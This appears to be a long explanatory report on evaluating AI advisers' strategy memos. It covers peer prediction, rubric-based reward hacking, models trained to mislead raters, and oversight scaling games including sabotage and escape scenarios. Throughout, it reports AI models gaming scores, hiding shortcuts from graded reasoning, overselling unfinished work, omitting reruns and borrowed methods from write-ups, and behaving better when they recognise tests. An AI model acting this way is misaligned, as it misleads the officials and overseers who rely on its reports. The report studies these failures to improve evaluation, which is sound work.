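In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19 in 2020, with and without each of 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast without a new policy was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. If the other team's median was close to the combined one, a forecaster who correctly expected 379,000 would have earned less than one who expected 280,000.

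One such miss doesn't prove that the forecasters were poor, since their full forecasts allowed for totals that high. However, a government could not have foreseen the miss from the teams' agreement. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

The way Karger and colleagues worded their questions would help with the memo. If an evaluator asks what will happen "if the government builds", forecasters may reason that it would build only if it had learned that limits were about to tighten. Karger and colleagues instead asked forecasters to assume that a policy starts immediately and everything else stays the same. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios and for judging how insightful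 an explanation is.

### Peer prediction for language models

Both methods so far need answers that are numbers or choices from a list, but an AI adviser writes pages of argument. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use *peer prediction* to score longer answers. A model's answer earns credit if it helps another model, which they call the expert, to predict what other models wrote:

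1. Several models answer the same question.
2. The expert estimates how likely model T's answer is, given only the question.
3. The expert reads model S's answer and estimates the probability again.
4. Model S earns the increase in the logarithm of that probability.
5. The evaluator repeats this for every pair of models and averages each model's scores.

Score of S = ln P(T's answer given S's answer) − ln P(T's answer)

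If reading S's answer raises the probability of T's answer from 0.10 to 0.20, S scores ln(0.20/0.10) = ln 2, or about 0.69. The probability of a long answer is tiny, but the calculation is the same. The idea is that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who can't solve it is little help in predicting a correct solution.

Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then used an expert about 60 times smaller than Llama to train it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second round restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a model judge nearly as large as Llama.

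Unusually, the method can work better when the expert is much weaker than the model being scored. Ordinary model judges did worse than random guessing when they faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the difference was more than 100-fold. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert depends more on the answers it reads, so an honest answer helps it more and a misleading one does more damage than it would to a strong expert, which can work out much of the answer alone.

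However, the pattern is uneven. The next table shows how often an honest copy of Qwen2.5-7B scored higher than a deceptive copy. Guessing would give 50%.

| Expert | Honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.1% |

An evaluator who chose the 3B model would have favoured the deceptive copy. Qiu and colleagues recommend first testing possible experts on questions with known answers.

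Detecting deliberate deception is also easier than detecting mistakes. In a test on models of up to 8 billion parameters, the best peer-prediction scores correlated at only 0.19 with whether individual answers were correct, compared with 0.24 for the best model judge. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A strategy memo is more like humanities work than mathematics, so these results give little reason to rely on peer prediction to score one.

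The truth serum can work with a single model. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, treated 64 answers from one small model as the panel and trained the model to give answers that scored well. The model was not given the correct answers during training. On true-or-false questions, the share of answers that changed under pressure from a user fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The training encouraged the model to report what it already believed, which reduces flattery but does not correct false beliefs that the model holds consistently.

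### Collusion and shared errors

Respondents may coordinate instead of answering honestly. Under reciprocal scoring, two friends on opposite teams could agree on a number, so Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership secret and scoring forecasters against several teams. The truth serum is harder to exploit. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that a large group can't get a higher information score by agreeing on a rule for answering than by being honest, and that giving the same answer regardless of belief scores zero. But if everyone answers a yes-or-no question with the opposite of what they believe, they get the same score as they would by being honest.

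Peer prediction can fail when too many models deceive. In a test with four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and an expert of similar size, deceptive copies outscored honest ones when they made up at least half the group. With a much smaller expert, honest copies still scored higher when half the group was deceptive, but the results were mixed when three of the four copies were.

Models can make the same mistakes without colluding, as Nee and colleagues' results on majority voting showed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%.

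Choosing models from different companies may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, and also when they were more accurate. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of model judges from different providers were about as similar as those of judges from the same provider. No method based on agreement can detect an error when all the models agree on the same wrong answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the probability of this the *shared-error floor*.

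The truth serum can do better than a majority vote when only a few respondents know the right answer. Suppose 90% of a group give the same wrong answer and 10% give the correct one, but respondents predict, on average, that the split will be 95% to 5%. The wrong answer would win a vote, but it scores ln(0.90/0.95), or −0.05, while the correct answer scores ln(0.10/0.05), or 0.69. A wrong answer would also score 0.69 if 10% gave it and the average prediction was 5%, so a high score is a reason to examine the minority's arguments but doesn't establish that its answer is correct.

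### What disagreement can prove

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that if two experts give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. This conclusion doesn't require a reward or a model of people's beliefs. If the experts agree, they may both be right or both be wrong.

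Suppose two model judges answer 20 yes-or-no questions about facts in the memo and disagree on 6. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of those 6, so their average accuracy can be at most 85%. If the government requires both judges to be at least 90% accurate, the evaluator knows that at least one has failed without knowing any of the answers. But their average accuracy could also be as low as 15%, because both could be wrong on the other 14.

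Sometimes the evaluator needs only the totals. In Corrada-Emmanuel's example, a human panel and GPT-4 each compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers:

| Grader | First answer better | Second answer better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

At least one of the graders must have been right on two thirds or fewer of the cases in at least one category. If both had been right on more than two thirds in every category, the first answer could really have been better in at most 5 cases, because GPT-4 chose it only 4 times. By the same reasoning, the second answer could have been better in at most 14 cases, and at most 4 could have been ties. These add up to only 23 cases, but there were 25.

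Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm would go off for any required accuracy above 46%, but the totals don't support a threshold that low. If the correct verdicts were 6, 15 and 4, both graders could be right on at least two thirds of every category.

Corrada-Emmanuel compares such a test to a smoke alarm, because it shows that something is wrong but not what. It can't identify the worse grader or detect an error that both share. It also works only when the possible answers form a fixed list, so it can test judges who choose between two memos but not the memos themselves. And it assumes that each question has a correct answer. Two judges may disagree about building and renting because they value security of supply differently, and the test would then indicate an error even though neither had made one.

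## What happens when a model is trained or selected for the score

Researchers tested most of the methods described so far on advisers that had not been trained to pass them. Once people use a score to choose answers or train models, it usually becomes a less accurate measure of quality, a tendency known as *Goodhart's law*.

### Three sources of pressure

The mildest pressure comes from users, who keep the answers they like. Suppose a ministry tries five advisers and renews its contract with the one whose memos officials find most convincing. The ministry has selected for persuasive writing as well as good advice, even though nobody tried to game anything. Developers also train later models on users' votes between pairs of answers.

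Choosing the highest-scoring of many samples optimizes the output further for the score. The adviser's software might write 100 drafts of a memo, have a model judge score them all, and deliver only the top one. The government might not know about the other 99.

Training on the score puts the strongest pressure on a model. In *reinforcement learning*, a developer has the model write many answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. After many repetitions, a trick that appeared in one draft in a thousand can become the model's usual style.

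### How much of the best of 100 is error

Suppose the drafts have an average quality of 60 out of 100, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 5 points. The judge's score for each draft is its true quality plus an error that averages zero. If quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, the real part of the gain from choosing the top score is, on average,

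real gain = apparent gain × q² / (q² + e²)

Here q is the standard deviation of quality and e is the standard deviation of the judge's error. The best of 100 scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average score, which gives these results:

| Standard deviation of judge's error | Score of the chosen draft | Its true quality | Share of the gain that is error |
|---|---|---|---|
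| 5 points | 78 | 69 | One half |
| 10 points | 88 | 66 | Four fifths |

The less accurate judge produces the higher score and the worse memo. A government that compared two suppliers by their own judges' scores would choose the one with the worse memo. A second judge whose errors are independent of the first's would give the better memo about 69 on average and the worse one about 66, so rescoring the winner reveals the problem. Averaging the scores of four independent judges before choosing also helps, because it halves the standard deviation of the error. With the more accurate judges, only a fifth of the gain would then be error.

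In this calculation, choosing from more drafts always improves the memo, but it may not if some drafts contain a trick that fools the judge completely. Suppose one draft in 50 gets full marks this way and is otherwise of average quality. With five drafts, there is a 10% chance that at least one contains the trick, and the average real gain from choosing the top-scoring draft is 3.7 points. With 100 drafts, the chance is 87% and the average real gain falls to 1.2 points.

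### Models that learned to convince raters

An early experiment on training with human feedback used questions with known answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. The training scores imitated human judgement. For the reading task, they came from a model trained either on careful ratings of similar answers or on ordinary users' votes on a chatbot site. A program scored well if it passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly used a few simple tests to check programs.

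People then judged whether the models' answers were right. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training score | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, careful ratings | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
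| Reading, users' votes | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The answers became more convincing but hardly more correct. In the first row, raters did worse than chance after the model was trained. The reading model learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to build consistent arguments for false answers. The programming model wrote less readable code that passed the raters' tests but failed on other cases.

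These models are now very old, and raters with more time might have caught more of the errors. But an official who has three minutes to read a memo is in much the same position as the raters. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that monitors a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at finding deliberately planted flaws but did no better than chance on these misleading answers.

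### Training on rubric scores

Rubrics give developers a more detailed score to train on, and one experiment suggests that this can work. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) extracted research goals and ten-item rubrics from published papers. They trained a model to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. For 100 goals, 25 machine learning experts compared plans from the original and trained models, with three experts per goal and 45 minutes for each comparison.

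| Criterion | Comparisons won by the trained model |
|---|---|
| Overall | 70.0% |
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The plans improved overall but became more complicated, which the experts complained about. The training judge had not detected this problem, and its marks for cost and effort rose throughout training. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model that had helped select the training data but did not supply the training scores, had detected it, giving lower marks for cost and effort as training went on.

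After about 120 steps of training, the two judges' overall scores also began to diverge. Goel and colleagues showed the experts only the version from step 100, so the 70% figure describes a model from before that divergence. They had also limited plans to 750 words, because earlier versions had grown much longer.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge to score its answers. Three leading models from different companies checked the criteria for which the trained model had newly earned credit. The share of new medical credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. About a third of all the false credits were for answers that met only some parts of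 a multi-part criterion.

A better judge did not solve the second problem, the rubric itself. On medical questions, the three leading models chose the answers of the model trained with the strong judge over the original model's for 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without it, they chose the original model's answers for 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

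The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, while 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. The short rubric for the memo has a similar imbalance, giving 10 points for things to include and deducting 2 for contradictory probabilities. An adviser trained on it would learn to add material. Mahmoud and colleagues' reference panel consisted of models, so we don't know whether human experts would agree with its verdicts.

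The trained model can also get credit just by claiming to have done the work. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that earned rubric points by stating that they were correct. When the researchers told the judge to ignore such claims and quote supporting text for each content criterion, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. In strategic advice, the equivalent would be a memo that claims to fully compare ten-year costs but gives no figures.

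Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used experts' preferences between reports to train a model that writes rubrics, then trained research systems on those rubrics (*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*). The systems improved on a benchmark, but model judges also score that benchmark, so it remains unclear whether experts would see any improvement.

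### When a model discovers a judge's weakness

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one known bias at a time in their judge. Depending on the bias, the judge added a bonus if an answer used certain words, praised itself, included a blessing or followed a particular format.

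The small model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight experiments. In the instruction-following task, it began exploiting favoured words at about step 116 and self-praise at about step 478. Early in training, the favoured words had appeared about equally often in good and bad answers, while self-praise had been more common in bad ones. A bias that correlates with good work is therefore easier to discover, and a short training run may end before the model finds the others.

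The damage could be large. On a health benchmark, the original model scored 42.8 and a model trained without the planted bias scored 47.4, but the one that learned to praise itself scored 36.1. Some of the exploiting models lost almost nothing on a general chatbot benchmark, so a good score there would not have shown that a model had avoided exploiting the bias.

### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

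A developer who finds evidence of cheating in a model's written reasoning might want to penalise it. Google's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, describes a small training run in which the model's written reasoning affected its score. By the end, the model used words associated with shortcuts 61% less often, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

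If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so grading the reasoning probably caused the model to mention them less often. The run was not used in any production model, but the result matters to anyone who reads an adviser's reasoning to check its memo. The government should ask the developer whether it has ever graded the content of that reasoning when training the model.

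### Hard-to-check work and recognisable tests

The same pressures may explain problems people see in everyday use. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described one AI safety researcher's experience, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On difficult tasks that were hard to check, the models often oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they had not. The researcher thinks AI systems are improving faster at making work look good than at doing it, and suspects that poor grading during training is the main cause.

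Asking a second copy of the model to review the work helped, but the first copy's write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that the first copy had achieved more than it had. Work that involved cheating could look better than honest work while achieving less. Reviewers were much more likely to notice cheating if the researcher told them what kind to look for. In one case, a model merged several approaches to a task without mentioning that one of them involved cheating, but it said so immediately when asked.

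This is one person's account of unusually demanding uses, and newer models may behave better. The researcher gave a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought similar ones would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree. Strategic advice is such a task, so an evaluator should ask the adviser directly what it left out, and tell reviewers to ignore any claims in the memo about its quality.

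Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Google's safety report considers both this and deliberate underperformance when it assesses whether its model could help someone build weapons, since a model that hid its ability would look safer. With advice, the more likely problem is that the model takes more care during tests than in ordinary use. Redwood Research describes similar behaviour in models that made excuses to AI reviewers about unfinished work but responded to the slightest hint from a human user.

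Suppose an AI adviser checks its sources for 95% of memos when it recognises a test and for 70% otherwise. If it recognises 80% of tests, the evaluator will measure a rate of 90%, but the rate for the government's real requests will be 70%. Invented names and unusually tidy questions can reveal that a request is a test. Evaluators can reduce this risk by sending test questions through the same system as real requests and by checking some of the memos that officials have already used.

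### What an optimiser would exploit in each method

Each method has its own weak point, and some defences have at least limited experimental support.

| Method | What an optimiser would exploit | Defence with some measured support |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence checks | Extreme probabilities, or answers that fit only the rules in use | Test other rules, as Paleka and colleagues did with ArbitrageForecaster |
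| Stability tests | Never changing the answer | Count rejected corrections as well, as Nee and colleagues did |
| Argument ratings | Fluent, confident writing | Train the judge on expert ratings |
| Expert panels | Short reading times and persuasive style | Ask about particular qualities, such as feasibility, as well as overall quality |
| Rubrics | Adding material and claiming to meet the criteria | Require supporting quotations, and compare with judges who don't see the rubric |
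| Debate | Long critiques and persuasive tricks | Limit the length, as Kenton and colleagues did |
| Scoring against other answers | Coordinated answers and shared mistakes | Try the method first on questions with known answers |
| Stand-in outcomes | Remembered cases and the formula for the score | Use new cases whose outcomes nobody knows yet |

Most of these defences have been tested against models that weren't trained to defeat them. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, for example, describes a judge that stopped overrating weak critiques, but training an adviser against that judge is future work.

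### Held-out checks and changing rubrics

The evidence is strongest for held-out checks. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment with the weak judge, the training score was still rising at the end, after the reference panel's score had peaked. On a separate health benchmark, the model lost a quarter of its improvement between steps 200 and 450. The direction of the scores is more informative than the gap between them. As *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out, a judge with a fixed bias shifts every score by the same amount, which can create a gap between two judges but can't make one's scores rise while the other's fall.

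A held-out check can become less reliable if developers use it too often. If they compare 20 versions of a model and keep the one with the best held-out score, part of that score is again luck. Goel and colleagues avoided this by using the human experts only once, after choosing the final version.

Changing the rubric during training also helps. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, trained a model to write missing sections of research papers. After each round, they created a new rubric that targeted the remaining differences between the model's writing and the original human text. The table shows scores from a judge not used in training, on a scale where the human text gets 10.

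| Model | First rubric | Second rubric | Third rubric (never used in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Trained on the first rubric | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Trained on the first and second | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

After the first round, the model seemed to write better than the human authors when judged by the first rubric alone. The second rubric showed that it had become worse in other ways, and its score on the third did not change. Training on the second rubric fixed these problems and also raised the score on the third. In a small blind test on their own papers, the researchers preferred the final model's sections to the original model's by 16 to 2. They had designed the method, so independent readers might be less favourable.

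Simple measurements can catch changes that a rubric misses. When Li and colleagues trained the same original model to continue stories, its rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, but its average sentence grew from 13 words to 27. The human text averaged 17. Adding a reward for matching human writing on such measures cut the model's average to 20 words without lowering its rubric score.

Another way to make a rubric harder to exploit is to repair its defects before training begins, as *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes. The paper also describes a method that leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step. An evaluator can also test a rubric by planting errors in reports. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) replaced three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible false ones. Rubrics built from specific evidence scored the original report higher in 93.9% of pairs, compared with 86.8% for rubrics written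 after an ordinary search on the question.

### Fresh experts and separate evaluations

Switching to another model judge may not be enough, because model judges can share a bias toward AI writing. Before Li and colleagues developed their new rubrics, two leading models compared AI-written paper sections with the published originals. They chose the AI versions in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge. With a model-written rubric, the AI versions won every comparison.

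Comparing models' judgments with those of specialists can reveal such biases. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had doctors and models compare the same anonymous answers. The models generally agreed with the doctors about which system was best, but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings had an average correlation of −0.2 with the doctors', compared with 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate of the three judges.

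The government should also keep suppliers from training on its evaluation, which is difficult once they know what it contains. It could publish general standards for good memos but keep the test questions and detailed criteria secret, and replace them after each contract. Even then, suppliers that submit many versions could learn from the results, so each should get only a few attempts.

For the memo itself, the evaluator should ask how many drafts the adviser's software wrote and how it chose among them. Suppose it wrote 100 drafts that scored 60 on average, and the winner scored 78. Two experts who had no part in the selection then rate the winner and several random drafts without knowing which is which. If they rate the winner about 9 points above the others, the judge was roughly as accurate as in the first calculation. If they see no difference, the judge's chosen draft was no better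 than a random one, and the decision to build should not rely on the 78.

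## Judging an adviser that is better than its judges

Fresh experts can catch a bad draft that a model judge wrongly rated highly, but only if they can tell good advice from bad. When an adviser is better at the subject than they are, a disagreement may mean either that the adviser made a mistake or that its advice reflects something they missed.

Suppose the government consults a newer adviser, which puts the probability that renters lose access at 0.60. All eight experts on the panel put it at about 0.25. Building pays for itself at any probability above 0.375, so the government should build if it accepts the adviser's estimate and rent if it accepts the panel's. The experts can explain why they think 0.60 is too high, but they would be just as confident if they had overlooked something.

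A simple calculation shows how this distorts scores. Suppose a judge is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, marks the adviser's answers against their own, and makes mistakes independently of the adviser:

| Adviser's true accuracy | Score from the judge | Disagreements in which the adviser is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58% | 50% |
| 90% | 66% | 79% |
| 99% | 70% | 98% |
| 70%, by copying the judge | 100% | No disagreements |

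An adviser whose accuracy rises from 90% to 99% makes 90% fewer errors, but its score rises by less than 4 points. An adviser that repeats the judge's opinions gets a perfect score, so developers who trained on these scores would reward agreement with the judge instead of accuracy.

Outsiders already struggle to settle disagreements between human experts. Carlsmith quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that the effective altruism movement spent ten years arguing about whether to believe Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano on AI alignment. Both are human and, according to Yudkowsky, honest. An AI adviser is not human, and people may not be able to assume that it is honest.

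### What the judge must still be able to do

Each method asks something different of the judge, so a capability gap damages some methods sooner than others.

| Method | What the judge must be able to do | How it can fail with a better adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence checks | Verify a logical relation between questions | The adviser is coherent but wrong |
| Stability tests | Tell relevant changes from irrelevant ones | The adviser reacts to a detail whose importance the judge doesn't see |
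| Argument ratings | Follow one step of an argument and judge how much it matters | The step depends on ideas the judge doesn't understand |
| Debate | Check the point in dispute | The opposing debater can't find the flaw either |
| Rubrics | Know in advance what a good memo contains | The best point is missing from the list |
| Expert panels | Recognise a good memo as a whole | The panel marks an insight as a mistake |
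| Scoring against other answers | Nothing about the subject | The other respondents share an error |
| Stand-in outcomes | Read a result | Success on the stand-in doesn't carry over |

An official can check the memo's sums without knowing anything about export limits. Judging whether the memo as a whole is good is much harder, because the official has to weigh every consideration, including any that the adviser left out.

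Splitting a hard judgement into easier ones can help, but Carlsmith doubts that it always will. He imagines a huge team of ordinary online workers evaluating new research in string theory, a highly mathematical area of physics. They would probably fail even if someone divided the work into many small tasks and AI systems debated the important points for them. Physicists judging superhuman string theory might be in the same position. He also cites a 2020 experiment by the research organisation Ought, in which splitting programming tasks was less efficient than giving each one to a single person.

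### Sandwiching

An evaluator can find out how well a method copes with a capability gap before the gap opens between AI and the best human experts. One way is *sandwiching*, which uses a model whose ability lies between that of non-experts and experts:

1. Choose questions that specialists can answer reliably and other people can't.
2. Have non-experts answer them without help.
3. Have similar non-experts use the method to supervise the model, and record the answers they accept.
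4. Have specialists mark both sets of answers.

The result shows how much of the gap the method closed:

share of gap closed = (assisted score − unaided score) / (expert score − unaided score)

Carro and colleagues' debate experiment was structured similarly but used known answers in place of specialists. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which closed 28% of the gap to a perfect score. Random guessing would have closed 15% of it, so debate provided only a modest part of the improvement the judges needed.

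For the memo, junior officials could use the method to review advice on a computing contract that the government's specialists know thoroughly. If the juniors accept bad advice, ministers have reason to doubt that the specialists would do better using the same method to judge an adviser more capable than themselves.

The test needs questions on which the specialists can be trusted, and they may disagree about strategy as much as anyone. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests also using research projects that finished after a model's training data ends, so that evaluators know how each project turned out but the model does not.

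### Planted flaws

In a *planted-flaw test*, the evaluator inserts known errors into a piece of work and counts how many the judge finds. The evaluator could swap two cost figures, drop the condition from a conditional claim, or cite a source that doesn't support the point. The judge should also review copies with no planted errors, because otherwise a judge who objects to every sentence would get a perfect score.

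The number of planted errors a judge finds can help estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose a judge finds 6 of 10 planted errors and 3 real ones. If real errors are as likely to be found as planted ones, the text had about 5 real errors, and about 2 remain. If they are half as likely to be found, it had about 10, and about 7 remain. With only 10 planted errors, the judge's true detection rate could plausibly be from 26% to 88%, so a useful test needs many more planted errors.

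Real errors may well be harder to find than planted ones. Wen and colleagues' detector caught planted flaws but did not help with the misleading answers that training had produced. Judges can also miss planted flaws. Wu and colleagues' hybrid method missed more than half of the revisions that made a report worse.

Bowkis and colleagues propose a more demanding test, in which one team has an AI hide errors in research papers and a second team tries to find them with AI help. These errors would be chosen to escape notice, so they should resemble dangerous errors more closely than random changes would.

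### Weak models in place of people

Researchers can also let a weak model play the part of humans and a stronger one the part of a superior adviser. The weak model teaches the strong one, and the researchers, who know the right answers, measure how much of the strong model's ability survives. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a measure called the *performance gap recovered*:

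performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's full ability − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60% and the student scores 75% but could have scored 80% with perfect teaching, the result is 0.75, because the student gained 15 of the 20 possible points. A result of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to raise this score. The copies beat a team of human researchers, but the improvement later vanished in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Anthropic reports in its technical account that the copies also gamed the score in ways the researchers had not anticipated. A method that works when a weak model is the teacher therefore needs another test before people rely on it. Small models also make different mistakes from people, and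 the student model may be much less persuasive than a future adviser.

### Oversight in four games

How quickly does supervision get worse as the gap grows? Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated this by having language models play games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. They used *Elo ratings*, a system from chess that converts a difference in ratings into a chance of winning:

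chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

G is the overseer's rating and H is the opponent's. An overseer rated 400 points below the opponent wins one game in eleven.

Each model had a general rating, based on users' votes between chatbot answers, and separate ratings for playing each side of each game. The researchers fitted lines showing how skill at each game rose with general rating, then used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed against an opponent whose general rating was 400 points higher than the overseer's.

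| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden enemy | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the true side | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots deliberate sabotage in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseer | 9.4% |

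Debate looks best only because guessing would succeed half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than no oversight at all.

These estimates already assume the best available chain of overseers. In *nested oversight*, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Smaller gaps make each step more likely to succeed, but every step has to succeed. Suppose general ability helps both sides equally, and the game favours overseers enough that they have an even chance against an opponent 400 points higher in general ability. Covering that gap in a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three equal steps, each succeeds 82% of the time, but all three succeed only 56% of the time.

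The figures are rough because they depend on extending fitted lines. The 10.0% for Backdoor Code is also hard to reconcile with the game results, in which even the strongest saboteurs did not significantly exceed 50% success against the weakest reviewers. Stronger models were more likely to write sabotage that worked, but they were no better at hiding it.

The opponents also had instructions to defeat the overseer, whereas an adviser may be trying to help. The results are more useful for comparing tasks than for predicting how often officials would catch a bad memo. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for forms of oversight in which general ability helps the overseer more than the opponent.

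Later experiments don't show a single pattern either. Debate misled the weakest model judge in Carro and colleagues' study, but Qiu and colleagues' peer prediction still worked with a very weak expert.

### Epoch AI's hidden answer

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI compared AI research with a human result that the models had not seen. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train language models after their initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. The human result was SDPO, a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

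Neither model's method came close to matching SDPO. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared results after similar amounts of time and counted only the changes the task allowed. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying existing methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

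Both models implied in their write-ups that they had succeeded. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned these reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own. Both also described their supposed innovations in detail while barely acknowledging the earlier work behind them.

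A reviewer who saw only the write-ups could have mistaken these projects for successes. The researchers judged the size of the gains against the human method and learned from the transcripts how the models had produced them. Carlsmith calls examining how work was produced *process-focused* evaluation, as opposed to *output-focused* evaluation of the finished work. An evaluator of the memo should likewise ask for the adviser's working records, including calculations it ran and then left out.

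The test needs a new hidden answer for each new set of models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out before the researchers finished, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but didn't mention this in its account of the work. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, so these models had trouble carrying out an idea as well as finding one.

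The test covers one innovation, and the first two models were worse at the task than the human researchers. It shows that overselling can mislead reviewers well before AI surpasses them. Experiments could expose the problem in this case, but nobody can run a comparable experiment on whether to build or rent.

### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

Bowkis and colleagues argue that research by AI systems could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if no system deliberately sabotages the work. Their argument starts with *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*. These tasks have no clear success criteria, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an experiment implies about a future AI system. Many strategic judgements also fit the definition.

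Human researchers also make mistakes on such tasks. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of 19th-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But Bowkis and colleagues also give several reasons why AI errors may be harder to find.

Training is the first. If developers reward work that people approve of, the errors that remain are the ones people don't notice. Wen and colleagues found direct evidence of this, as their raters approved many more wrong answers after the model was trained. Models' tendency to cheat or mislead on hard tasks is also well documented. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples. People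 can still catch many of these errors fairly easily, so the figures don't show how many would escape a careful reviewer.

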